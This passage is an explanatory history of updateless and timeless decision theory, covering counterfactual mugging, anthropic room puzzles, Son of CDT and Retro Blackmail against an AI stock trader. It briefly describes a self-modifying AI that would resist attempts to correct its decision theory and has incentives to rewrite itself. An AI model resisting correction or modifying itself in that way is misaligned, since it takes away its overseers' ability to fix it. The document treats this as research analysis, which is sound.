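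refuse: 0.5 × (1 − q) × 1,000,000 = 500,000 − 500,000q

Paying is better by 1,000,000q − 500,500, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 50.05%. With Nesov's smaller prize, the threshold is 50.5%.

Before the toss, the agent would pay up to the same difference to be bound to hand over the $1,000 on heads. This assumes that the agent values every dollar equally, that the predictor will take the binding into account, and that the agent would otherwise refuse to hand over the money.

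| Predictor's accuracy | Highest price for a binding |
|---|---|
| 100% | $499,500 |
| 99% | $489,500 |
| 75% | $249,500 |
| 51% | $9,500 |
| 50.05% | $0 |

The agent would pay less to bind itself as it grows more confident that the coin landed heads. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and the agent catches a glimpse of the coin that leaves it 99% sure of heads. If it can still bind itself in a way the predictor will have foreseen, the binding is worth 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $9,010. The binding becomes worthless once the agent is more than about 99.9% sure. If the agent had already bound itself and then became certain of heads, it would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the binding.

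These prices also depend on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. With Nesov's amounts, being a payer is worth $4,950(1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000p, so you should want to be a payer only if p is below about 33%. Above that, the agent has no wish to bind itself and there is no conflict. But Nesov's setup gives you no reason to expect a No-mega, and a timeless agent refuses because it has seen the coin, not because it might meet one.

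### Why resolving to pay is not enough

An agent with no contract to sign might resolve, before the toss, to pay if the coin lands heads. One of Nesov's commenters thought this was all anyone needed, arguing that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, then when Y turns up, "you'd better bloody well do X".

A timeless agent can't follow this advice. When the coin lands heads, the agent runs its decision procedure on everything it has observed, which now includes a memory of having resolved to pay. With or without that memory, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth 0.

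This is consistent with the theory letting an agent treat its copies' choices as its own, because those copies run the same program on the same input. In the August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a decision as settling what your source code S returns on an input X, where X is all your memories and sensory data. X contains no result before the toss and contains "heads" afterwards, so S is then computing the answer to a different problem, just as a pocket calculator uses the same circuits to compute different answers for 123 × 456 and 123 × 457.

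In the earlier agent's diagram, then, the later choice has its own node, and resolving to pay adds no arrow to it. The earlier agent knows its own source code, so it can go through the calculation above and conclude that it will refuse. It then has to treat the refusal as a fact about the future, much as Strotz's second kind of consumer treats later disobedience as a constraint on the plan.

A binding changes this by giving the earlier choice some influence over the later one. A contract does so by changing the payoffs. If refusing carries a $1,500 penalty, the later agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,500, so it pays the $1,000 while still following TDT. A rewrite of the source code replaces the computation that would have refused. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* that agents with free access to their own source code have "a cheap method of precommitment".

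In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky compared an irrevocable resolution, which the agent carries out without reconsidering, to a button that locks in the choice. An agent that could make such a resolution would pay, but only by ceasing to follow TDT, as in Meacham's point about willpower.

Committing to a single payment also requires you to foresee that particular problem, and the agent in Nesov's thought experiment doesn't foresee it. An agent that expects a predictor to make it some offer of this general kind has a reason to rewrite its whole decision procedure, not just one choice. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory treats this as an AI safety concern, since dynamically inconsistent systems have an incentive to modify themselves and self-modification is inherently risky. It took several more years to work out what a timeless agent would turn itself into.

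### If you might be the simulation

Several of Nesov's commenters proposed a way to justify paying without giving up the update. They suggested that the predictor might make its forecast by running a perfect simulation of you and telling the simulation that the coin landed heads. You couldn't tell whether you were the simulation, so hearing "heads" wouldn't prove that the coin had landed heads.

Suppose the predictor runs one such simulation on tails and none on heads. On a natural way of counting, someone who hears "heads" is then equally likely to be the real person after heads or the simulated person after tails. Paying is again worth 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500, provided the simulated person cares about money that goes to the real one. A timeless agent would therefore pay even after updating on everything it had heard.

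This doesn't help in the general case. The predictor might not simulate anyone. It might only check which decision theory the agent follows and deduce the agent's answer from that. An agent that knows this knows it is the real one, so it refuses to pay, even though the sums of money are the same. LessWrong's encyclopedia describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined, which is fair if the predictor's method is unspecified, but the answer is a definite no if the agent knows it isn't in a simulation.

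### Versions with less to object to

Many people sympathize with the refuser because, after heads, paying does you no good. LessWrong's entry separates cases like this one, where the benefit goes to a possible self you turned out not to be, from cases like Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent ends up better off. Chris Leong and Cousin_it, both forum members, independently devised a variant that removes this difference. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

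If you hear "heads", your answer affects only what you would have received on tails, so paying looks like a loss of $100. The same is true if you hear "tails". An agent that updates on what it hears and refuses either way gets nothing, while an agent that has bound itself to pay either way gets $9,900 for certain. A timeless agent might avoid this outcome by noticing that the two situations mirror each other and treating its two answers as the output of a single computation, as it does with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. That reasoning depends on the symmetry, which the original problem lacks.

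*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game that doesn't need a benefactor with strange motives. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob reasons well and knows how Alice plays. If she never shows her card, he always says one half and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that any card she hides is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average.

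Suppose Alice has drawn a low card. If she is a timeless agent, she shows it, because showing it saves her 25 cents and she no longer counts the dollar she would have lost on a high card, since she knows her card is low. Before the draw, she would have paid up to 25 cents to bind herself to keep low cards hidden.

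## Updateless decision theory removes the update, August 2009 to 2010

In August 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposed an algorithm that pays in counterfactual mugging without having to bind itself beforehand. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he treated a decision as determining what an agent's source code S returns on input X, and asked what would follow if S returned one output, Y, rather than another.

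One consequence is that any program that calls S with input X receives Y. Some programs that never call S change too, because they contain a different subroutine whose result depends logically on what S returns. Dai treated the physical universe as one more program, with S somewhere inside it. The designer gives the agent a list of world-programs P₁, P₂, … to care about, and a utility function over their execution histories E₁, E₂, …, which are complete records of how each program runs. When an input X arrives, the agent does the following:

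1. Take one possible output Y and suppose that S returns it on input X.
2. Estimate how each world-program would then run. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which produces a probability distribution P_Y over the histories.
3. Work out the expected utility of those histories.
4. Repeat for every other possible output, then return the one that scored highest.

As a formula, the agent returns

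Y* = argmax(Y) Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩).

If what you want in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, you can give each program a fixed weight and score its histories separately. The weights serve as prior probabilities, and no input changes them.

The theory soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In the notation used earlier for TDT, the two theories look like this:

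TDT(s) = argmax(a ∈ A) Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(⌜TDT(s) := a⌝ □→ Oᵢ **| s**)

UDT(s) = argmax(a ∈ A) Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(⌜UDT(s) := a⌝ □→ Oᵢ)

The missing term is the final "| s", which is the update. According to LessWrong's entry on the theory, the first version of UDT "simply drops the observations".

Dai's proposal has no causal diagram. When Drescher's agent considers action 6, Dai's algorithm puts "6" in place of the call to S, runs the world-program and gets a value of 6, so the agent never falsely infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7. Yudkowsky thought the "mathematical intuition" subroutine left unexplained the work that a diagram would have to do. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he interpreted UDT as a "never-updated weighting on all possible universes", with a causal diagram for each universe. Dai acknowledged that he had no systematic way to handle uncertainty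 about mathematics.

### The program for counterfactual mugging

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program. It uses Nesov's amounts, but the predictor asks for the money on heads. In outline:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin = heads and S("heads") = pay:
        take 100 from balance
    if coin = tails and Predict(S, "heads") = pay:
        add 10,000 to balance
```

The agent gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two runs, world(heads) and world(tails). Suppose it now receives the input "heads". It looks through both runs for anything that depends on what S returns for that input, and finds something in each. In world(heads), the program calls S directly. In world(tails), nobody asks the agent for money, but the predictor works out what S would return if it heard "heads". With a perfect predictor, the results are:

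| S("heads") | Balance after world(heads) | Balance after world(tails) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays. Before the toss, the plan to pay was worth $4,950 more than the plan to refuse, and hearing "heads" does not change that. A timeless agent would have given the tails column a weight of zero and refused.

Dai's agent doesn't need to think it might be a simulation, because the tails run depends on S's answer no matter how the predictor works that answer out. If the predictor makes mistakes, the agent has to estimate how much more likely the predictor is to predict "pay" when S returns "pay".

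The program still uses the two 0.5s after the agent knows how the coin landed, because they represent how much the agent cares about each run, not what it now believes about the coin. The designer fixed them in advance. *Another attempt to explain UDT* likewise treats the equal weights as an assumption of the problem, so learning which branch you are in makes no difference. Dai had reached the theory through the cosmologist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If that is true, the tails run is as real as the heads run, and seeing heads gives you no reason to stop caring about the tails run. But an agent that thinks only one of the runs is real needs some other reason to care about both.

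Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. Drescher said his own book had also argued for keeping the original odds, "even in mundane scenarios". Dai had posted a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001. At the time, he thought this way of reasoning was so alien that probably nobody could practise it.

In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky later distinguished TDT from UDT by which problems are fair to each. A problem is fair to TDT if your payoff depends only on what you do given the inputs you actually received. UDT can also handle problems in which your payoff depends on what you would have done given other inputs.

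### Learning from an urn

Dai's second program addresses whether an agent that never updates can learn. The program draws ten balls, one at a time, from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, it gives S the colors so far, and S returns a number p as its probability that the next ball is red. The agent scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so it loses heavily when it is confident and wrong. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the agent gives every order the same weight.

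Suppose the first ball was red, and S has to choose p for that input. In half the orders, the first ball is white, so the program never calls S with this input. Nothing else in those runs depends on p, so they add the same amount to the total whatever S returns. In the other half, four of the nine remaining balls are red. The part of the expected score that depends on p is therefore

0.5 × [4/9 · log₂ p + 5/9 · log₂(1 − p)].

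This is highest at p = 4/9. Conditioning on the red ball gives the same answer, because it only changes the 0.5 to a 1, which doesn't affect the best value of p.

The same reasoning applies to every later draw, so S always returns the fraction of remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. S's predictions were 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and then 0 for the last three balls, for a total score of −7.98. An agent that always answered 0.5 would have scored −10.

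Bayesian updating is therefore a shortcut that works when the possibilities an observation rules out don't depend on the agent's response to it. It fails if we change the rules so that, whenever the first ball is white, a predictor adds p points to the agent's score, where p is the number S would have returned after a first red ball. Scores in the runs that start with white now depend on p too, and the best p rises from 0.44 to about 0.61. The agent has learned nothing new about the urn, so p is no longer its probability that the next ball is red.

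In both programs the agent chooses its output for one input at a time. In UDT 1.1, Dai's 2010 version, the agent chooses a whole policy instead. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes an agent of this sort that finishes its expected-utility calculations before any input arrives and then only looks up the output.

### The argument from reflective consistency

In the comments on Dai's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he still couldn't handle counterfactual mugging. Dai replied that his agent never updates on the coin. Yudkowsky had missed that part of the post, and blamed a lack of sleep. On further reflection, he wrote that there "may be an argument which forces" Dai's theory, much like the one that had led him to TDT. He gave it in a single sentence, which one can expand as follows:

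1. You expect to face counterfactual muggings.
2. By your present expectations, an algorithm that pays in them will do better than one that refuses.
3. A good decision algorithm doesn't make you wish you had a different one.
4. So a good algorithm for you will pay in the muggings you expect.
5. Dai's algorithm pays in them, and nobody has found a simpler one that does.
6. You should accept the simplest algorithm that passes the test in premise 3.
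7. So you should accept Dai's algorithm, unless someone finds a simpler one.

The argument against TDT depends on premise 3. Without it, a timeless agent could admit that it would once have paid to bind itself, and still hold that refusing is right after the coin has landed. But premises 1 to 4 cover only muggings the agent expects. Dai's agent also pays when the mugging is a complete surprise, and that conclusion requires premise 6.

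Yudkowsky's remarks about causal agents show why consistency isn't enough. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. It will make itself take one box whenever the predictor reads its code after 7, because the rewrite can affect those predictions. If the predictor read its code at 6:59, the agent will still take both boxes. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes this combination as reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would not choose to rewrite itself again. He thought an agent with common sense would conclude that it should have been using TDT from the beginning, but CDT doesn't include that kind of common sense.

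An agent whose algorithm contains a date can therefore pass the test in premise 3. A designer might prefer an algorithm without a date because it is simpler, but that seems a weaker reason for an agent that has already seen the coin land heads to give up $100.

A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests a more practical reason why an agent might adopt a general algorithm instead of a list of promises. The agent may expect its future self to have more computing power, and so to be better at working out which policy is best. It then does better to make that future self updateless and leave the calculation for later than to commit to a specific policy now.

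Premise 5 was also less certain than it seemed. When Yudkowsky credited Dai with a reflectively consistent algorithm, Dai answered that he hadn't found one yet, because the proposal still had "huge gaps". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT would keep their own properties over time.

Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the theory still worked if the coin was an unknown digit of pi, and whether there was a formal way to describe how your choice relates to a copy of you in a world you have ruled out. He also wanted to be sure that the theory had no consequences "even more startling" than the one he had already noticed for anthropic reasoning.

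### The red room and the green rooms

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that you exist, or from your position among all existing observers. In Yudkowsky's example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) wake up in green rooms. You see that your room is red.

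If you are in a red room and think of yourself as a random draw from the copies that exist, you will be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because a red room was guaranteed on tails and extremely unlikely on heads. Dai's agent acts as if the chance of tails were still 50%, because the heads program and the tails program have equal weight and each calls S exactly once with the input "red room". A bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1 on heads is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to the agent. The copies in green rooms don't affect the bet, because they receive a different input.

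Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", and saw two ways to interpret it. The agent might be following the Self-Indication Assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more copies of you exist. The extra copies under heads then raise the odds of heads by an enormous factor, and finding yourself in a red room lowers them by the same factor, because only one of those copies is in a red room. Or the agent might have given up anthropic reasoning altogether.

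Yudkowsky noted that without anthropic reasoning you couldn't even conclude that you are probably not a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance out of random matter and has false memories. Some theories in physics imply that most brains are of this kind. A universe full of them is like the heads world, in that a vast number of copies have disordered experiences and very few have orderly ones like yours. Someone who reasons as if they were a random draw from the copies would take their own orderly experience as strong evidence against that universe, but Dai's agent would not act on it that way.

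Anthropic updating also has a drawback, which Yudkowsky showed in September 2009 with another example involving rooms. This one uses an unknown binary digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is 1, 18 copies of you wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, the numbers are reversed. Someone then offers a deal to all the copies in green rooms. If they all accept, every copy in a green room gains $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all your copies.

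Before going to sleep, you would value a policy of accepting at 0.5 × (18 − 6) + 0.5 × (2 − 54) = −$20. If you then wake up in a green room and update on that, your probability that the digit is 1 rises to 90%, and accepting is worth 0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60. So you accept a deal that you would have paid earlier to keep yourself from accepting. Dai's agent leaves both weights at 0.5, so it refuses.

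The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to keep the 90% and still refuse. Each copy would count only its share of the responsibility for the group's decision, which is 1/18 if the digit is 1 and 1/2 if it is 0. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 + 0.1 × (−52)/2 = −$2. Yudkowsky found this distasteful, but he was also uncomfortable concluding that he was a Boltzmann brain.

Armstrong later developed a theory for such problems in *Anthropic Decision Theory*, presenting it as a practical way to secure certain gains without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory. Yudkowsky wanted more than that from UDT. He wrote in a later discussion that he hadn't yet fully adopted UDT, partly because he couldn't interpret it as advice about what to believe.

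### Doing what the creator would want

Dai tried another formulation in the comments on his post. He imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Dai assumed that the two designers' choices were logically independent, so each would want their own AI to defect. But two timeless AIs that knew they were running the same theory would cooperate, so each designer would have to add an exception to make their AI defect.

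Dai then took it as an axiom that a good algorithm needs no exceptions, and arrived at the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Suppose the creator had unlimited time and computing power, and wrote a table listing the best output for every possible input. When the agent receives an input, it works out which output the table would list and returns it. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging because the creator would have filled in the table before the coin toss. One reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

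Yudkowsky objected that all the complexity was hidden in "would want". Dai replied that the creator's beliefs, values and decision theory at the time of coding would determine the table. He conjectured that an AI built by a creator who followed TDT would be equivalent to one that followed TDT itself. This conjecture can't be right for counterfactual mugging if TDT includes the update. A creator who follows TDT and fills in the table before the toss will write "pay" beside "heads", whereas an agent that follows TDT will refuse to pay once it hears "heads".

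Another commenter asked what would happen if the game began before the agent existed. Suppose the predictor tosses its coin and makes its prediction, and then the creator, unaware of the game, starts coding the agent. Later the agent learns that the coin landed heads and that the predictor is waiting for $100.

The answer depends on the creator. A causal creator writes "refuse" in the table, reasoning that the table can't affect a prediction that has already been made, so an instruction to pay can only lose money. Once Dai understood that the prediction came before the coding, he agreed that the agent wouldn't pay. A timeless creator who hasn't seen the coin reasons that the prediction depends on what goes into the table, gives heads and tails equal weight, and writes "pay". But a timeless creator who has already seen the coin land heads writes "refuse".

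The algorithm in Dai's original post inherits its creator's weights, though it doesn't inherit the creator's decision theory in this way. If the creator has seen the coin land heads and gives world(tails) a weight of zero, the agent will refuse to pay. Meacham had faced the same difficulty in choosing the initial probabilities for his cohesive theory.

Yudkowsky later raised a related doubt about whose probabilities should count. If a predictor with well-calibrated odds regularly offers favorable muggings, you should want to be someone who pays, even if your own prior gives the coins different odds. Another participant replied that an updateless agent can account for this by comparing its prior probability that the coin lands heads and the predictor offers the game with its prior probability that the coin lands tails and the predictor offers the game. Those probabilities already reflect the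 predictor's skill at choosing its offers.

The commenter who had asked about the earlier game suspected the problem went back further than the creator. If another agent had built the creator, consistency might require using that agent's beliefs instead of the creator's. The commenter couldn't turn this into a claim that anyone could prove or disprove, but pointed out that an agent creates its own later states, so its decisions shouldn't depend on which of its past selves we call its creator.

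## What a self-modifying timeless agent would become: the analysis of 2014 and 2015

An agent that rewrites its own source code creates the program that runs next, so its beliefs and decision theory shape that program much as a human designer's would. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein worked out what a causal agent would create. They were answering an objection to their line of research, that programmers don't need to find the right decision theory because an intelligent system that keeps losing money through its decision theory will notice and fix it. They replied that such a system would fix some of its mistakes and resist attempts to fix the rest. They also presented their research in a shorter paper for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence.

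### What a causal agent would write

The example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

At time 1, a causal agent sees that whatever it writes will end up in both copies. If it leaves its code alone, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, it will get 2, so it makes the change. But if it misses that chance, then by time 3 the other copy is a separate machine that the agent's choice can't affect. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent declines the rewrite it would have accepted at time 1, and defects.

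The agent has the same preferences at both times, but Soares and Fallenstein concluded that preferences alone don't determine which act is best. The answer also depends on how the agent works out what would happen if it acted differently. They called the preferences and this method together an "optimization target". A causal agent's target changes because the agent treats everything its present act can't causally affect as fixed, and this includes more of the world as time passes. The agent can foresee the change and has a reason to prevent it. It therefore rewrites itself at time t to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to causal counterfactuals drawn at time t.

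The resulting program, which Yudkowsky had already described with a 7 a.m. cutoff, is usually called Son of CDT. *Son of CDT*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, calls the time when the program is written "a special moment of magical significance" for it. Son of CDT behaves much like a timeless agent towards predictions that are causally downstream of that moment, and like a causal agent towards all others. Any further programs it writes keep the same cutoff.

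Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* applies this to copies. An agent that rewrote itself at 7 a.m. will cooperate with a copy made after 7 and defect against one made before 7, even though the older copy rewrites itself at 7 in exactly the same way. This one rule covers every problem the agent will face, so it doesn't need a list of them.

Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that a causal agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems". Son of CDT shows that this class excludes every problem in which the predictor's information dates from before the rewrite.

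### Retro Blackmail

This gap wouldn't matter much if nobody could exploit it. Soares and Fallenstein designed a blackmail case to show that somebody could.

As in the evidential blackmail case, an artificial agent trades stocks, and an honest researcher can predict it perfectly from its source code. This time the researcher has built a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and it can be stopped only if the agent sends the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

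In the simpler version, which Soares and Fallenstein call Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent has no chance to prepare. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay never receives the threat. A causal agent can see this too, so it rewrites itself to refuse if it gets the chance before the researcher obtains its code.

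In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent then gets a chance to patch itself so that it will refuse to pay, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Both know the situation, and the researcher has to predict whether the agent will patch itself. The agent would be better off doing so, because the researcher could then work out from the original code that it would patch itself and refuse, and would not release the virus.

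A causal agent declines the patch. Soares and Fallenstein give its reasoning as a monologue, roughly as follows. The researcher is predicting an instance of me that starts from my original code, and my choice has no causal effect on what that instance does. If it patches itself, the researcher won't blackmail me, whatever I do now. If it doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and I will want to be able to pay. So the patch can't help me and might hurt me. The predicted instance reasons the same way as the agent and declines the patch, so the researcher releases the virus.

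Let p be the agent's probability that the other instance declines the patch. With probability p, taking the patch turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million; otherwise it makes no difference. The agent therefore assigns the patch an expected value of −50p million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein point out that p could be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch. It would then lose $149 million in total, believing that it would have lost $150 million with the patch.

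The agent would decline the patch even if it were offered before the researcher had seen any code, because the researcher is going to read the original version, which no later act can change. So the date of the prediction doesn't matter. Son of CDT treats a prediction made next year from last year's code as something it can't influence.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* recommends that people resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. A footnote adds that humans face almost no Son-of-CDT problem, since nobody predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. This seems right for humans, but software is different because developers keep old versions of a program, and anyone who steals one is in the researcher's position.

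### Two repairs

Soares and Fallenstein describe two changes to CDT. The first is to have the agent choose a whole policy without updating on what it has seen. With this change alone, a causal agent refuses to pay in the simpler blackmail case, but it still pays in Retro Blackmail because it thinks its choice can't affect a prediction made from its original code. The second is to have the agent evaluate each option by supposing that its algorithm's output changes, not only its physical act. UDT makes both changes.

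One version of UDT chooses a policy by searching for mathematical proofs. In Retro Blackmail, it goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst (losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million) and looks for a proof that some policy would lead to each one. It finds no proof that paying would lead to losing nothing, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher is predicting the same algorithm. The search ends there, and the agent refuses.

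TDT makes the second change but not the first. Soares and Fallenstein extended their conclusion about CDT to evidential agents, but they didn't work out how a timeless agent would rewrite itself. The rest of this analysis is a new derivation that applies their method to TDT.

In Retro Blackmail, when a timeless agent considers accepting the patch, it supposes that the instance in the researcher's prediction accepts too, so there is no virus and it loses nothing. On the hold-fixed reading of TDT, it would pay once it had seen the virus, so without the patch it would lose $100 million. The patch is therefore worth $100 million to this agent, whereas a causal agent might pay $49 million to avoid it. On the recompute reading, the agent refuses to pay even after it has seen the virus, so it doesn't need the patch.

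### The same offer at three moments

Counterfactual mugging is harder for a timeless agent. In Yudkowsky's version, a perfect predictor asks for $1,000 on heads and gives $1,000,000 on tails to anyone who would have paid on heads. Someone offers the agent a single chance to accept a free rewrite that will make it pay when it hears "heads". We assume that the agent knows it isn't a simulation, and that the predictor forecasts what the agent will finally do, so it also has to model the agent's decision about the rewrite.

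Suppose first that the offer comes before the predictor has read the agent's code. The rewrite then helps cause the prediction, so even a causal agent counts its effect on the million dollars. Either agent values the rewrite at $499,500, which is what binding itself is worth against a perfect predictor, and accepts the offer.

Now suppose that the predictor has already made its forecast, but the agent hasn't seen the coin. Let p be the causal agent's probability that the forecast was "will pay". The two options are worth

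accept: 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × p × 1,000,000

refuse: 0.5 × p × 1,000,000

Accepting lowers the causal agent's expected payoff by $500 whatever p is, so it refuses. The timeless agent intervenes on the output of its decision about the offer, and the forecast depends on that output. It expects $499,500 if it accepts, since the forecast would have been "will pay", and nothing if it refuses, since the forecast would have been "won't pay". It accepts, and would accept even if the coin had landed an hour earlier, provided it hadn't learned the result.

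Finally, if the coin has landed heads and the agents have seen it, both refuse the rewrite for the same reason they would refuse to pay, because it costs $1,000 and they no longer give any weight to the million on tails.

| When the offer comes | Value to a causal agent | Value to a timeless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $499,500 (accepts) | $499,500 (accepts) |
| After the prediction, coin unseen | −$500 (refuses) | $499,500 (accepts) |
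| After the agent has seen heads | −$1,000 (refuses) | −$1,000 (refuses) |

The causal agent stops wanting the rewrite once the predictor has made its forecast. The timeless agent is limited by what it has learned rather than by what has already happened, so it stops wanting the rewrite once it knows how the coin landed. The causal agent also updates on what it learns, so if it had seen the coin before the predictor made its forecast, it would refuse for the same reason as the timeless agent.

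The assumption that the predictor models the rewriting decision matters only in the middle row. If the predictor looked at the old code and ignored the coming offer, it forecast "won't pay" whether or not the agent accepts. The rewrite would then cost the timeless agent $500 on average too, so the agent would refuse. If r is the probability that the predictor took the offer into account, the rewrite is worth 500,000r − 500 dollars on average, so the agent would accept if r is above 0.1%.

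### Three possible rewrites

So far the agent could only accept or refuse one rewrite. An agent with full access to its own code could write any program, and three are worth comparing.

The simplest modification is to keep TDT and add an exception, such as "if a predictor asks for $1,000 after a fair coin lands heads, pay". This is enough if the agent expects to meet only that problem, but it doesn't cover a predictor that uses a die or asks for something other than money. A broader exception, such as "pay whenever a predictor asks", would make the agent pay even when being a payer loses money on average. Suppose a predictor rolls a ten-thousand-sided die, gives payers $1,000,000 if it shows 1, and asks for $1,000 on every other roll. The expected value of being a payer is then 0.0001 × 1,000,000 − 0.9999 × 1,000 = −$899.90, so the agent would need a further exception for cases like this.

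The second candidate, which we can call a snapshot agent, is a program that stores the agent's beliefs at the time of the rewrite and from then on follows the policy that looks best according to those beliefs. It pays in the mugging with the fair coin and refuses in the one with the die, without needing a separate rule for either. It can still learn in the ordinary sense, as Dai's agent did with the urn.

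The third candidate is full UDT, with a prior that is older than anything the agent has ever observed.

To compare them, let s₀ be everything the agent has observed by the time of the rewrite. TDT scores the option of writing a program that follows policy π as

V(π) = Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(⌜rewrite := π⌝ □→ Oᵢ | s₀).

This is Hintze's formula for TDT, applied to the decision about what to write. The snapshot agent follows the policy π* with the highest score. When it later receives an input s, it performs π*(s) without replacing s₀ with s and rescoring the policies. The three theories differ in what comes after the vertical bar. In TDT it is everything the agent has observed so far, in a snapshot agent it is everything the agent had observed by the time of the rewrite, and in full UDT it is nothing.

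A TDT agent's own preferences lead it to become the snapshot agent. Any program it could write follows some policy, whether the program adds an exception or implements full UDT. The snapshot agent's policy has the highest score by definition, so the other two can at best equal it. The exception scores lower if the agent expects problems that the exception doesn't cover. Full UDT scores lower if using the older prior would lead to an act that the agent now considers a mistake, in a situation the agent thinks might still come up.

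This result resembles Soares and Fallenstein's, in which a causal agent's successor keeps the causal counterfactuals the agent had when it wrote the successor, except that a timeless agent's successor keeps the agent's beliefs from that moment instead. The argument assumes that the agent can work out which policy is best, and that other people respond only to what its program does, not to how it is written. It doesn't settle whether a snapshot agent would later want to rewrite itself again, the kind of question Demski and colleagues study.

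A commenter on the post *Two Types of Updatelessness* drew the stronger conclusion that reflective consistency forces full updatelessness. The commenter inferred this from a case in which someone offers today to rewrite you so that you will pay in a counterfactual mugging tomorrow. Under ordinary expected utility theory, you should accept. But you receive the offer before you see tomorrow's coin, so it gives you a reason to write a program that ignores tomorrow's result when it chooses a policy, not one that also ignores what you learned yesterday.

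A later reply in the same discussion is more accurate. It describes choosing a policy from the agent's own prior as the "trivial solution" to the problem of reflective consistency, because the policy already produces the behavior the agent would want to change to. When a timeless agent is about to rewrite itself, its beliefs at that moment serve as the prior.

### Monday's coin

A snapshot agent and a full UDT agent behave differently when a bet depends on something the agent knew before the rewrite. Suppose a timeless agent sees a fair coin land heads on Monday and rewrites itself on Tuesday. On Wednesday, it meets a predictor that used Monday's coin for a counterfactual mugging and now asks for $1,000. The snapshot agent refuses because it already knew on Tuesday that the coin had landed heads, so it gives tails no weight. The full UDT agent gives heads and tails equal weight and pays.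 If the predictor had used a coin that landed on Wednesday, both would have paid. The two readings of TDT give the same results here because nothing the agent does affects the coins.

On Tuesday, the timeless agent can see that full UDT and a snapshot agent would behave differently. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a predictor has based a mugging on Monday's coin. It then expects writing full UDT instead of a snapshot agent to lose it 0.1 × 1,000 = $100 and gain it nothing. On Sunday, it would have valued paying in that mugging at 0.1 × 499,500 = $49,950. A snapshot agent written on Sunday therefore pays on Wednesday, while one written on Tuesday refuses. The time of the rewrite affects the agent's behavior from then on, much as the 7 a.m. rewrite time does for Son of CDT.

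Given how the coin landed, refusing on Wednesday at least leaves the agent $1,000 better off than paying would. The two-sided mugging of Leong and Cousin_it asks for $100 on either result and bases its reward on what the agent would have done on the other. If it uses Monday's coin, refusing no longer leaves the agent better off.

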